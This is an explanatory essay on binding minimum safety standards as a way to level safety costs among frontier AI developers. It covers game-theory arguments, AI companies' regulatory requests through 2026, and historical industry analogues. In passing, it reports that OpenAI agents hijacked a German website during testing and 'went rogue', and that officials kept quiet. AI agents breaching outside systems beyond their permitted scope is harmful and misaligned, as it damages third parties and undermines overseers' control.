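# Mandatory minimum safety standards as a way to equalize safety costs among AI developers

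## What a binding safety floor is and why it might level competition

A binding safety floor is a minimum safety standard that the law requires every covered developer to meet, with a penalty for falling short. In artificial intelligence, the proposal mostly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, though each law defines this group differently. Supporters want a floor partly to protect people from unsafe products, the usual reason for safety law, and partly to level competition. A company that spends on safety may lose business to one that doesn't, and a law that makes both spend would remove that disadvantage.

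That handicap, the safety cost, is the money, computing power, delay or lost performance that a developer accepts to make a system safer. Researchers also call it the alignment tax when the aim is alignment, which means making a system reliably do what people intend. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, the New York legislator Alex Bores uses two imaginary companies to show how competition can shrink this cost. Company A tests a model for six months. Company B tests for three, launches first and takes some of A's market. A then tests its next model for only three months, and later models for two and then one. This is a race to the bottom, in which each developer cuts safety because its rivals do or might.

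### What a floor is not

A developer that makes a voluntary safety commitment can later drop it. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) criticizes voluntary safety codes because nobody enforces them and they protect only as well as the weakest participant behaves.

A disclosure duty is binding, but it only requires a company to publish something, such as a safety plan or test results, and doesn't specify how safe the product has to be. A company could comply by honestly reporting that it did very little testing. Real laws mix the types. Bores sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier models. As he described the bill before the governor signed it, it required developers to publish a safety plan and report critical incidents, which are disclosure duties. It also required them to follow the plan and to hold back any model that their own tests found would unreasonably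 risk catastrophe. Those duties govern conduct, so they belong to a floor, though a company that writes its own plan has some say in how high its floor is.

A licence is permission that a company must obtain before it acts, whereas a plain floor lets the company act first and answer for any breach afterwards. A regulator can make meeting the floor a condition of the licence, so the two are often combined, but waiting for an official's approval is an added burden.

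Liability makes a company pay after someone has been harmed, whereas a safety floor sets a standard in advance. If courts could charge developers for all the harm they did, cutting safety would rarely be profitable and the case for a floor would be much weaker. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, gives reasons to doubt that courts can. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in online information, are too diffuse to attribute to one company. Others could exceed the company's total assets, which are the most it can lose, so it has little reason to care about damage beyond that amount.

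### The level-playing-field argument

The claim that a safety cost stops being a disadvantage once every competitor bears it can be set out in five steps:

1. Safety is costly to the developer that provides it.
2. A rival that skips the cost gains ground.
3. A rule can impose the cost on all competitors.
4. An equal cost leaves their relative positions unchanged.
5. So developers will pay it, and may even ask for the rule.

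Each step can fail.

Askell and colleagues list many costs of safety, including testing, data curation, research on social effects, making a self-driving car go slower, and declining to build a lucrative product. Companies recover some of these costs. For example, when customers complain about an unreliable model, the developer fixes it without any law. The argument that a safety floor levels competition concerns only the costs that a company never recovers through sales or avoided lawsuits. A floor that demands no more than companies already do to please customers doesn't level competition, because no company was losing out by doing it.

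Whether a developer gains by skipping safety costs depends on how much speed is worth and on what buyers can see. An early developer can lock in users and get scarce hardware, data and researchers before its rivals. Askell and colleagues assume at least a moderate advantage of this kind. They admit that it may not exist, since followers can learn from the leader's research, and some studies find that late entrants often do better. They present their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios, not as a forecast. Buyers mostly can't tell which model is safer, just as airline passengers can't inspect an aircraft's software. If they could, they would pay less for the less safe model, and the company that cut corners would suffer for it.

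A rule can impose the cost on everyone only if the law reaches every serious competitor, the regulator notices breaches, and the penalty for a breach outweighs the gain. Askell and colleagues doubt the first condition. They write that AI companies can relocate fairly easily, so a national rule might set countries competing for developers instead of making anyone careful. Bores answers this kind of worry with New York's cybersecurity rules for financial institutions, which took effect in 2017 without driving Wall Street out of the state. His other example, New York's SHIELD Act of 2019, seems more useful to somebody drafting a rule. It covers any business that handles New Yorkers' information, so a company could not have escaped it by moving its office.

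A mandatory standard does not necessarily burden all competitors equally. Suppose the law makes both of Bores's companies test for six months. B loses the three months it had gained by testing less, and any remaining gap between them comes from their engineering. But the standard levels competition less if six months of testing ruins a small company and barely affects a large one, or if a third company outside the law sells to the same customers.

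A safety floor that costs both companies the same still costs them money, because both now launch later than B used to and forgo the revenue. They will comply, whatever they think of the rule, if breaking it would cost them more. But they will ask for the rule only if they value what they get in return (fewer disasters, less public anger, a clearer conscience) more than what they all give up. Askell and colleagues believe that many AI companies would prefer less risk than competition pushes them to take. Critics writing in Tech Policy Press are less trusting, and point out that companies that called themselves pro-regulation in 2023 later opposed particular bills.

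### Hockey without helmets

The standard illustration is much older than the AI debate. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) begins with a 1969 *Newsweek* report, written shortly after a stick had gone into the brain of the Boston player Teddy Green. One player told the magazine that not wearing a helmet was foolish, but that he didn't wear one "because the other guys don't". If the league forced them, he added, "we'd all wear them and nobody would mind". Another player, Don Awrey, had seen Green's injury and said he would wear a helmet from then on, no matter what anyone thought, but Schelling noted that he still played without one.

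A column in the Taipei Times (2005), retelling the version in Schelling's later book *Micromotives and Macrobehavior*, explains why a sensible player might go without a helmet. He sees and hears slightly better, or looks more frightening, so his team is a little more likely to win. Once his opponents take their helmets off too, he loses that advantage but is still in more danger.

Schelling described the general form of this situation. Each person in a group chooses between restraint and no restraint. Whatever the others do, each does better without restraint, but each is also better off the more the others show it. There is some number, which Schelling called $k$, such that if at least $k$ people restrain themselves, even they end up better off than if nobody had. Those who hold out do better still, so the arrangement needs a contract or some coercion to survive. This threshold matters for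 the design of a floor because $k$ need not equal the whole group. A law that misses a few competitors may still leave the ones it binds better off than they were with no law at all. If $k$ does equal the whole group, a single holdout is enough to leave the others no better off than they were without the law.

The helmet case was easy partly because everyone at the game can see whether a player is wearing a helmet. Schelling warned that he was assuming people could observe one another's choices, and that such cases are often especially easy to deal with. He contrasted them with vaccination, which nobody can check by looking. Safety testing of an AI model is more like vaccination, because it happens inside the company and outsiders know of it only through records.

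The imagined rule also covered everyone, since a league controls who plays in it and a team cannot take its players without helmets to a laxer league and still compete for the same trophy. It burdened each player about equally, and Schelling explicitly assumed identical payoffs for all. Hockey also rewards almost only relative performance. A league hands out the same number of wins whether or not players wear helmets, so teams lose almost nothing under equal restraint, whereas AI companies do give something up when they all slow down.

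The history of hockey helmets fits the parable less neatly. The column states that players who vote in secret ballots almost always favour a helmet rule, but it cites no ballot, and the evidence in Schelling's article comes from one unnamed player, whom *Newsweek* took to speak for many. When the National Hockey League made helmets compulsory in 1979, some people in the sport objected. Gray's *NHLers Oppose Mandatory Helmet Rule* quotes the coach Don Cherry, who thought helmets would lead to more careless use of the stick, and the defenceman Doug Wilson, who thought he played better without one. According to the hockey writer Sal Barry (2019), the rule bound players who entered the league after June 1, 1979, but anyone who had turned professional earlier could opt out by signing a waiver. Only about 30 percent of players still went without helmets in the season before the rule, so most had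 started wearing them before the league required it.

In 1992 the NHL made helmets optional again, hoping that television viewers would recognise the stars. Apart from five veterans who already played without one, only one player took up the offer in the regular season, and only for a few games (Barry, 2016). Schelling drew a distinction that matters for designing a safety floor, between arrangements that hold by themselves once everyone has adopted them and those that need permanent enforcement. By 1992 helmets looked like the first kind, perhaps because habits had changed or perhaps because they had been that kind all along.

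AI safety could be the other kind, where the temptation to skip the safety work is greatest when almost everyone else is doing it. Suppose four evenly matched developers are in a contest where the first to finish takes everything, and skipping the safety work is enough to beat rivals who do it. If the other three skip it, a developer that also skips it raises its chance of winning from nearly zero to one in four. If the other three do it, skipping it raises that chance from one in four to near certainty. Real AI markets are less stark because several companies can prosper at once, but a regulator who relaxed enforcement because everyone was complying would be taking a bigger risk than the hockey league did.

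### How the argument reached AI

In 2019, Askell and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI companies. They described responsible development as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each company expects to gain by not cooperating. Cooperating here means maintaining an acceptable investment in safety while still competing on everything else.

Their model has two developers. Write $a$ for what the first one expects to get if both invest in safety, $b$ if it alone invests, $c$ if it alone skips, and $d$ if both skip. If it puts the chance that the other will invest at $p$, then investing makes sense when

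$$p\,a + (1-p)\,b > p\,c + (1-p)\,d.$$

Any measure that might help must change at least one of these five quantities. Developers can trust each other more ($p$ rises), gain more from shared safety ($a$ rises), lose less when a rival lets them down ($b$ rises), gain less by cheating ($c$ falls), or suffer more when everybody cheats ($d$ falls). On this account, regulation either removes the option of skimping on safety or makes it more expensive, which lowers $c$ and $d$.

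The inequality also shows when promises could be enough. If $a$ is larger than $c$, a developer that is confident that its rival will invest prefers to invest too, so reassurance might work. If $c$ exceeds $a$ and $d$ exceeds $b$, skipping is the better choice at every value of $p$, and trust won't help unless the payoffs change. People who favour industry cooperation and people who favour law disagree largely because they think different cases describe AI. Askell and colleagues note that the single-round model tends to be too pessimistic, since companies interact repeatedly and can reward or punish each other's conduct. They also expect the problem to be worse when the leading developers are close together.

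They then ask why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, self-regulation, liability and market pressure have together raised the "bottom" to a level that regulators and consumers generally accept. This is very nearly the argument for a binding floor, but they instead recommend four strategies for cooperation within the industry. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) summarizes these as communicating risks and benefits, technical collaboration, more transparency, and incentives to meet standards.

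They caution that companies' support for any common restraint doesn't show that the public should want it. A price war is also a collective action problem. The firms in it would all like it to stop, but their customers are better off if it continues. A safety floor is justified only if it reduces harm to people outside the companies.

Later writers centred the proposal on the legal minimum. Brookings called in 2024 for enforceable standards that apply uniformly, with market rewards for companies that exceed them. In April 2025 Steven Adler argued in his newsletter post *Don't rely on a "race to the top"* that minimum safety practices must "lift up the floor". Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has popularised the idea of a race to the top, in which a visibly careful leading company puts pressure on the others to be careful as well. Adler accepts that this pressure does some good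 but objects that it doesn't reach every developer, or doesn't reach them soon enough. His example is that Meta published a safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did. A floor is meant for companies that this pressure doesn't move because they don't care how they compare with the safest.

Some people who worry about the race favor an alternative to a floor. An opinion piece from Rep. Liccardo's office in the US Congress proposes a "referee" in place of a regulator. The referee would judge which products are safest, and every company in the market would earn a benefit or a sanction based on the standard those products set. Developers would then keep competing on safety after clearing any fixed minimum. The piece also argues that requiring developers to publish safety protocols and test results is unlikely to achieve much, because model testing is still unreliable. The referee would face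 the same problem, since it would have to use those tests to rank models.

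## How to read AI companies' requests for binding safety rules

If the level-playing-field argument is right, some developers should be willing to ask for a law that costs them money, and several have done so since 2023. Nearly all of them ask for national rules on the most powerful models. But they give three different reasons, often in the same document, and each reason supports a different kind of law.

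### Equal costs, a single rulebook and public trust

A company that wants equal costs already pays for some safety measure, or would be willing to, and wants its rivals to pay too. It needs a rule strict enough to require something new of its rivals, since a weaker one would leave it no better off. It has little reason to care which government makes the rule, so a strict California law would do if it covered every serious competitor.

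Other companies mainly want one national rule in place of many state rules because it would make compliance cheaper. A lax rule serves that aim at least as well as a strict one. At a Washington panel in December 2026, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, called for a consistent standard for all 50 states. He warned that inconsistent standards burden small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The usual way to get a single national rule is pre-emption, in which a higher level of government bars lower levels from setting their own, possibly stricter, rules.

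Companies may also want binding rules in order to gain public trust. If people are afraid of AI, every developer sells less, including the careful ones. A rule meant to reassure the public needs inspectors people trust, but it doesn't need to cost all competitors the same. It might even work without making AI safer, if it looked convincing enough.

Readers can easily mistake an AI company's wish for a single rulebook for a wish to equalize safety costs. They can tell the two apart by asking whether the company would accept a federal minimum that left stricter state laws in place. Those laws keep costs equal if they bind every competitor, but they leave companies with more than one set of rules to follow.

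### What the companies asked for

OpenAI made the first prominent request for binding rules. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should create an agency to license the most capable models and revoke licences when necessary. He also called regulation "essential". Fifteen months later, Tech Policy Press noted, he was lobbying against a safety provision in SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of frontier models and let the state's attorney general sue developers. In a critical history of OpenAI's lobbying, the blogger jeanne-s writes that the company urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, which he did. OpenAI's stated reason was that such rules belong at the federal level.

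When the White House asked for ideas in early 2025, however, OpenAI suggested that the federal government work with developers "on a purely voluntary and optional basis" rather than under a binding rule. In the company's submission, Lehane (2025), then its vice president of global affairs, proposed that participating companies be protected from state rules on the security of frontier models, and he named SB 1047 as an example. He counted 781 AI bills introduced in the states that year. He also used the level-playing-field argument against state laws, which he said are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones.

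Anthropic took a different position from OpenAI on state regulation. In June 2025, Semafor reported that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation "far too blunt" and asked for a national rule requiring leading companies to disclose their safety policies. That September, Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, the California bill that followed SB 1047, and made the equal-cost argument almost explicitly. It wrote that without the law, developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs in order to compete, and that the bill would create "a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory, not optional". Anthropic said it preferred federal law to a patchwork of state rules, but it supported the bill without waiting for a federal law. As Anthropic described it, the bill would mostly equalize disclosure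 rather than the amount of safety work.

Five months later, in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, regardless of what rivals did. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of published commitments about testing models and adding safeguards as they become more capable. The change is good evidence that voluntary commitments are fragile, and some evidence that developers believe restraint puts them at a disadvantage when rivals don't share it. It doesn't show how large that disadvantage would have been.

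SB 53 would not necessarily have prevented the change, because it holds each developer to a published framework that the developer writes itself. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the newsletter writer thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance document for SB 53 separate from the scaling policy. He takes this as a sign that companies will, if necessary, submit one text for the law and keep another "for real".

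Both companies asked for federal law in June 2026. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a national framework built on what the state laws have in common, and a stronger role for CAISI, the federal body that tests AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, concluded that OpenAI had specified pre-emption "far more fully" than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors that everything else would depend on. This imbalance is to be expected if OpenAI mainly wanted a single rulebook, but measurement is also harder to specify than pre-emption.

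Anthropic made its proposal a week later. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that he had previously asked only for transparency because, while the risks were vague, detailed rules could have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. Now he wanted outside testing of models above a computing threshold, and he wanted the government to be able to block those that posed unacceptable risks. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Quartz (2026) reported that the accompanying framework included civil penalties that were tied to a company's global annual revenue and would rise with repeated violations.

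On July 28 employees of the leading developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which initially had more than 1,100 signatures and later passed 1,300. They asked Washington to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to Fortune (2026). Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* records that OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) summarized the thinking as a belief that no lab can slow down alone. The same belief supports equalizing safety costs, but the signers asked for the means to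 slow down and didn't propose requiring any company to do so.

OpenAI made its clearest call for a binding rule on September 9, when Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation", with common tests, independent assessment, cybersecurity protections and incident reporting. He relied heavily on public trust, arguing that a technical lead will matter little if people and governments don't trust AI enough to adopt it. He came closest to arguing for equal costs when he called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. He had also reversed his position on the states, writing that they should keep raising their standards until Congress acts, and he endorsed four California bills. Twelve days later, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* extended the request to common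 measurements and incident reporting across countries.

Between those two posts, Amodei (2026) set out three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this step and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. The other steps were coordination among companies in democratic countries and then between governments, including authoritarian ones. Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would allow more time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Altman agreed on the need for pacing and promised to match the evaluator commitment, while Elon Musk, who leads the developer xAI, replied "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

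Both companies published again on November 30. Democrats were then about to take control of both houses of Congress, as Stanton (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. In OpenAI's post, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed a starting point for shared safety standards and argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

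*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and outside evaluators inside the companies. The law would also limit how fast AI systems could improve their own successors and tie the pace of development to progress on safeguards. Amodei wants it to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a more capable model can help build the next one, but Anthropic plans to try only 14 days voluntarily, according to *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), from the Greek technology outlet InfoCom. A company motivated by equal costs would behave this way, accepting a long delay if its rivals had to and a short one otherwise, but so would a company that expected no such law to pass.

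In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei wrote that any federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

### Who objects

The Trump administration has opposed even modest rules. In February 2026 the White House told a Utah senator that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, and called it "unfixable". According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and would have protected whistleblowers. It cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. President Trump argues that strict rules could slow American progress and let China catch up. He refused a slowdown after Amodei's September essay, and Alberto's *The AI Industry Has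 Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

Some objections come from inside the industry. Meta refused in 2025 to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went well beyond the EU's AI Act. Meta's chief scientist signed the July letter, but that signature doesn't commit the company to a different position. CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, but he signed it. The group's economist estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that figure is extra tax revenue from faster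 adoption of AI, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that it rests on CCIA's own assumptions.

Other critics want more than the companies are asking for. Common Dreams, in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), judged Amodei's November proposal more detailed and explicit than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, but reported that safety experts thought it would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, replied to Amodei, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." From the other side of politics, Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

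### Four checks

A reader who has to judge a request can put four questions to it:

1. Does it ask for more than the company already does?
2. Would it bind the company's closest rivals?
3. Does it carry penalties?
4. What did the company lobby for when an actual bill was pending?

A request can fail one of these and still be worth granting. For instance, a rule that only confirms existing practice can stop companies from abandoning that practice.

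Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is one such request. Anthropic acknowledged that the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already follow, so it was asking for almost nothing new of itself. The bill also covered its closest rivals. Anthropic named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar practices, and expected the law to hold every covered model to that standard. It also warned that the threshold, $10^{26}$ computing operations used in training, might miss some powerful models. Companies that broke their published commitments would face fines, though whether those fines are large enough to matter is a separate problem.

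Anthropic's lobbying record is fairly good. It publicly backed SB 53 while the bill was still pending, when support could make a difference. Its record on the tougher SB 1047 is more mixed. In 2024 it first asked lawmakers to narrow the state's power to act before any harm had occurred, and after amendments it told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A year later it praised SB 53 for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier bill. Its requests of June and November 2026 go much further than SB 53, which counts against the suspicion that it supported a light rule to keep a heavier one away.

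OpenAI's request of September 2026 shows a nearly opposite pattern. It goes beyond the company's past conduct in at least one respect. Lehane wanted a duty to give prompt written notice to organizations whose security an AI model breaches during development or testing. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* included a Reuters report that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website that spring, and that company officials had learned of it weeks earlier and kept quiet. If the incident was serious enough for the proposed rule to apply, the rule would have required OpenAI to act differently.

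The rules would apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier, which should include OpenAI's main American competitors. Lehane wanted to exempt startups and small developers, and added that frontier safety policy should not become a policy on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He reasoned that most of these models compete on cost and control, well behind the frontier. As long as that stays true, exempting them would not harm a level playing field. But if an open-weight model reached the frontier, a broad exemption would free one of the developers it is most important to bind. OpenAI had signed an industry letter in favour of open models that July. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, noticed that Anthropic had not, although Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open models.

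The September post calls the rules mandatory, so a reader can assume there would be some penalty for breaking them, but the post doesn't mention one or indicate how large it would be. Lehane also doesn't commit OpenAI to any particular bill in Congress. He says only that the company expects to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". Jeanne-s points out the danger of such promises. If a company always prefers some better rule to the one proposed, its claim to support regulation can never be disproved, because "every concrete proposal is the wrong one".

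OpenAI's lobbying record is the weakest part of its case. Lehane writes that the company "has supported" SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both became law in 2025, the same year he had asked the White House to shield developers from state rules on frontier-model security. The four California bills he endorsed in September 2026 had already passed the legislature, and Newsom signed two of them the same day, so the endorsement came too late to require much sacrifice from OpenAI or have much effect. Jeanne-s adds that OpenAI supported a state bill in 2026 to protect developers from liability for critical harms, and that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million to Leading the Future, a group that lobbies against AI regulation. The couple gave their own money, and Jeanne-s is an opponent of the company, but the account is still relevant to what OpenAI's leaders want from lawmakers.

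Lehane admits that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills before, and says it reconsidered after a recent jump in capabilities. That may well be true. OpenAI's own agents had gone rogue that summer, and it would be more worrying if the company had learned nothing from that. But it would have published the same blog post if it had feared a public backlash. A better test will come when Congress considers a definite text. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the largest developers, originally barred states from adding certain obligations. In November 2026 one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, announced a change that would let more protective state laws survive. A developer that wants its competitors to bear the same safety costs can support the new version, but one that wanted a single set of rules nationwide has lost most of what it was asking for.

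### When the request is self-interested

When Anthropic asked for mandatory testing in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance, or was using frightening scenarios as marketing. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that the call had a "foul taste" and linked it to Anthropic's market position. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to go public, and a reputation for responsibility may help with that. A respectable theory supports the suspicion, since a company can gain from a rule that costs its rivals more than it costs the company.

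Self-interest is still a poor reason to reject a company's request, because the level-playing-field argument already assumes that companies are self-interested. The public can also gain from the rule if the safety measure works. Companies sometimes support bad rules, as Askell and colleagues' price-war example showed, but their support is not itself a reason to reject a rule. Writers in Tech Policy Press who attacked AI companies for their reversals still agreed with Amodei that the industry needs transparency requirements, since it "gains its power from information asymmetries".

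A company's motive is more useful for deciding which parts of its proposal to read most closely. A company drafting its own regulation will probably be precise about the parts it wants and vague about the parts that would constrain it, as the Institute for Security and Technology found with OpenAI's blueprint. Liability provisions need the same close reading. Amodei opposes letting compliance with a safety law protect a company from lawsuits, whereas OpenAI in 2025 asked for liability protections for companies that joined a voluntary scheme. A legislator could adopt the testing duties from either company's proposal and leave out any liability protections. If the company then withdrew its support, the legislator would learn that it had wanted those protections.

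## What happened when other industries asked for binding safety rules

Nobody yet knows how a strict AI law would affect the companies now asking for one. But companies in other industries have asked for binding safety rules and got them, so there is some record of who paid and who gained. Five examples are English factory owners, American meatpackers, the makers of ozone-destroying chemicals, American toy makers and the cigarette company Philip Morris. Of the resulting laws, only the ozone treaty and the limits on child labour in English potteries seem to have cost the main competitors roughly the same, and the evidence for the potteries is thin.

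### Working hours in English factories

In 1863, 26 large pottery firms in Staffordshire, including Wedgwood, petitioned for a law limiting child labor. They wrote that they deplored the harm but could not end it by any agreement among themselves. Marx cites the petition in *Capital Volume One* as proof that competition stops even willing employers from shortening hours on their own. Parliament extended the factory law to potteries in 1864.

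The pottery firms' petition is very close to the level-playing-field argument. Much of the industry worked in one district under one parliament, and a limit on hours applied to every pottery there. However, the petition is only evidence of what the firms wanted, not of what the law then cost them. The firms were also large, so small potteries may have paid more.

Marvel (1977) argued in *Factory Regulation* that the Factory Act of 1833, which limited children's hours in textile mills, favoured steam-powered mills over water-powered ones. Water-powered mills relied more heavily on children, and they had to stop when the river was too low and make up the time with long shifts later. Steam-powered mills could keep regular hours all year. If Marvel is right, the owners of steam-powered mills gained from the Act because it cost their rivals more than it cost them.

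The economic history *The Industrial Revolution* gives grounds for a more charitable reading. Small mills and water-mills were "the worst in every respect", and competition was already driving them out of business by 1833. A law written purely to protect children would therefore have hit them hardest anyway, and the Act may not have caused their later decline. Galbi (1994), in *Child Labor and the Division of Labor*, adds that the share of children in cotton factories had fallen significantly before any effective law, because experienced adult workers had become available. A mill owner who had already replaced most of his child workers with adults had little to lose from the Act, whatever he thought of child labour.

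Parliament also paid inspectors to enforce the law. The most influential of them, the subject of Martin's *Leonard Horner*, administered the Act for 26 years, mainly in the Lancashire textile district. The Act didn't ruin the economy, though opponents had predicted it would. Foreign mills weren't covered, but Britain was so far ahead in textiles that this was a fairly mild test of whether a country can regulate alone. Martin writes that by the end of the century, the law governed the hours of women and children in all major branches of manufacturing.

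### Meat inspection in the United States

The Chicago meatpackers wanted inspection because they were losing foreign customers. Between 1879 and 1881, Germany and other European countries banned American pork, citing diseases such as trichinosis, a parasitic infection people catch from undercooked meat. American meat exports fell from $134 million in 1881 to $69 million in 1882. *Playing the Defense* (Newman, 2024) recounts how the largest packers, Armour, Swift and Morris, at first hesitated to ask for inspectors because asking would look like admitting their meat was unsafe. They changed their minds once they saw that a government stamp could help advertise their meat.

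Congress passed a meat inspection law in 1891. Inspection was compulsory for exports and optional for meat that crossed state lines, and taxpayers paid for it. Inspected products sold for an eighth to a quarter of a cent more. Several countries then lifted their bans, and exports recovered from $59 million in 1889 to $114 million in 1900.

Inspection also created a new disadvantage, this time for the big packers. When an inspector condemned a diseased animal, the packer lost the animal's value, while a small rival with no inspector could sell a similar animal as food. Thomas Wilson of Morris & Co. told a House committee in 1906 that smaller firms "have no losses for condemnation; they have no expense for this inspection", which gave them "a tremendous advantage". He wanted Congress to bring those firms under the same rules, and he did not object to any number of inspectors, "provided we do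 not have to pay for them".

Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, published in February 1906, described filthy conditions in Chicago's meatpacking plants, and meat sales fell. A Senate bill by Albert Beveridge would have imposed strict inspection and sanitary rules and made the packers pay for the inspectors. The packers' allies in the House kept the inspection and sanitary rules but shifted the cost of the inspectors back to taxpayers, and the House version became law.

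President Theodore Roosevelt had warned against that change. In his message to Congress, printed in *Conditions in Chicago Stock Yards* (Reynolds and Neill, 1906), he asked for a fee of no more than 8 cents on each animal slaughtered. He said he would have preferred the government to pay, but if inspection depended on an annual appropriation, Congress could defeat the law by voting too little money once the public lost interest. The Department of Agriculture already couldn't afford to send an inspector to every plant that wanted one.

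Newman has no sympathy for Roosevelt, but his account suggests that the worry was sound. After 1906 a packer needed inspection to sell across state lines. Inspection was free but rationed, and small firms came last because the department decided which plants were big enough to justify an inspector. A plant it judged too small had to give up its interstate business. A fee would have cost every packer about the same per animal and paid for an inspector wherever there were animals to inspect.

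The sanitary rules also cost small packers more, because many had to rebuild, and some had to buy separate machines for jobs they had done with one. Newman reports that the number of interstate packers fell from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910. The industry put the law's effect on prices at three to five cents a pound, or roughly a quarter of the total. Armour's profits rose from 6 percent of its net worth to more than 9 percent over the same four years. The Chicago packers' share of federally inspected slaughter grew from 60 percent in 1908 to 69 percent in 1919, then slipped to 58 percent by 1929 as trucks and grocery chains changed the trade.

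The packer count and the price estimate may be skewed, because they come from a trade journal and packers had reason to blame the government for expensive meat. The drop of 623 interstate packers may also include firms that stayed in business by selling only within their own state. Still, a two-thirds drop in four years is hard to reconcile with a rule that burdened all packers equally.

Historians disagree about what the packers wanted. Many treat the 1906 law as a public-health measure that Roosevelt won over the industry's resistance. Gabriel Kolko argued in 1963 that the big packers had lobbied for it to build a cartel with the government's help. Newman, a fellow of the libertarian Mises Institute, takes a middle position, arguing that the packers mostly reacted to hostile bills and rewrote them to suit themselves. Libecap's *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection*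 (1991) traces the 1891 law partly to the packers' enemies, the local slaughterhouses and farmers whom cheap refrigerated beef was displacing.

Newman is persuasive about the lobbying but less so about his view that the public lost. Reynolds and Neill, whom Roosevelt had sent to Chicago, rejected most of the statements people offered them and reported only what they had checked in person, though Newman dismisses them as critics of big business who told the president what he wanted to hear. They saw workers shovel meat off dirty floors, and they saw cans labeled as government-inspected when inspectors had looked only at the animals at slaughter. The new law extended inspection to the stages after slaughter, and Newman concedes that federal regulation improved the quality of meat.

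### CFCs and the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers once put in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. In the mid-1970s DuPont owned more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1974 two chemists proposed that chlorine from CFCs was destroying the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, and meanwhile lobbied for delay.

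The United States then regulated alone. It banned CFCs in non-essential aerosols in 1978, according to an OECD paper. European governments rejected this approach, and their producers kept selling CFCs. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) cites an estimate that DuPont and other American manufacturers lost 20 percent of the global market because of the ban. The ban probably didn't cause all of that loss, since Johnson Wax and other consumer companies had begun to drop CFC aerosols in 1975. With too many factories and too few buyers, American producers couldn't raise their prices in real terms for more than a decade.

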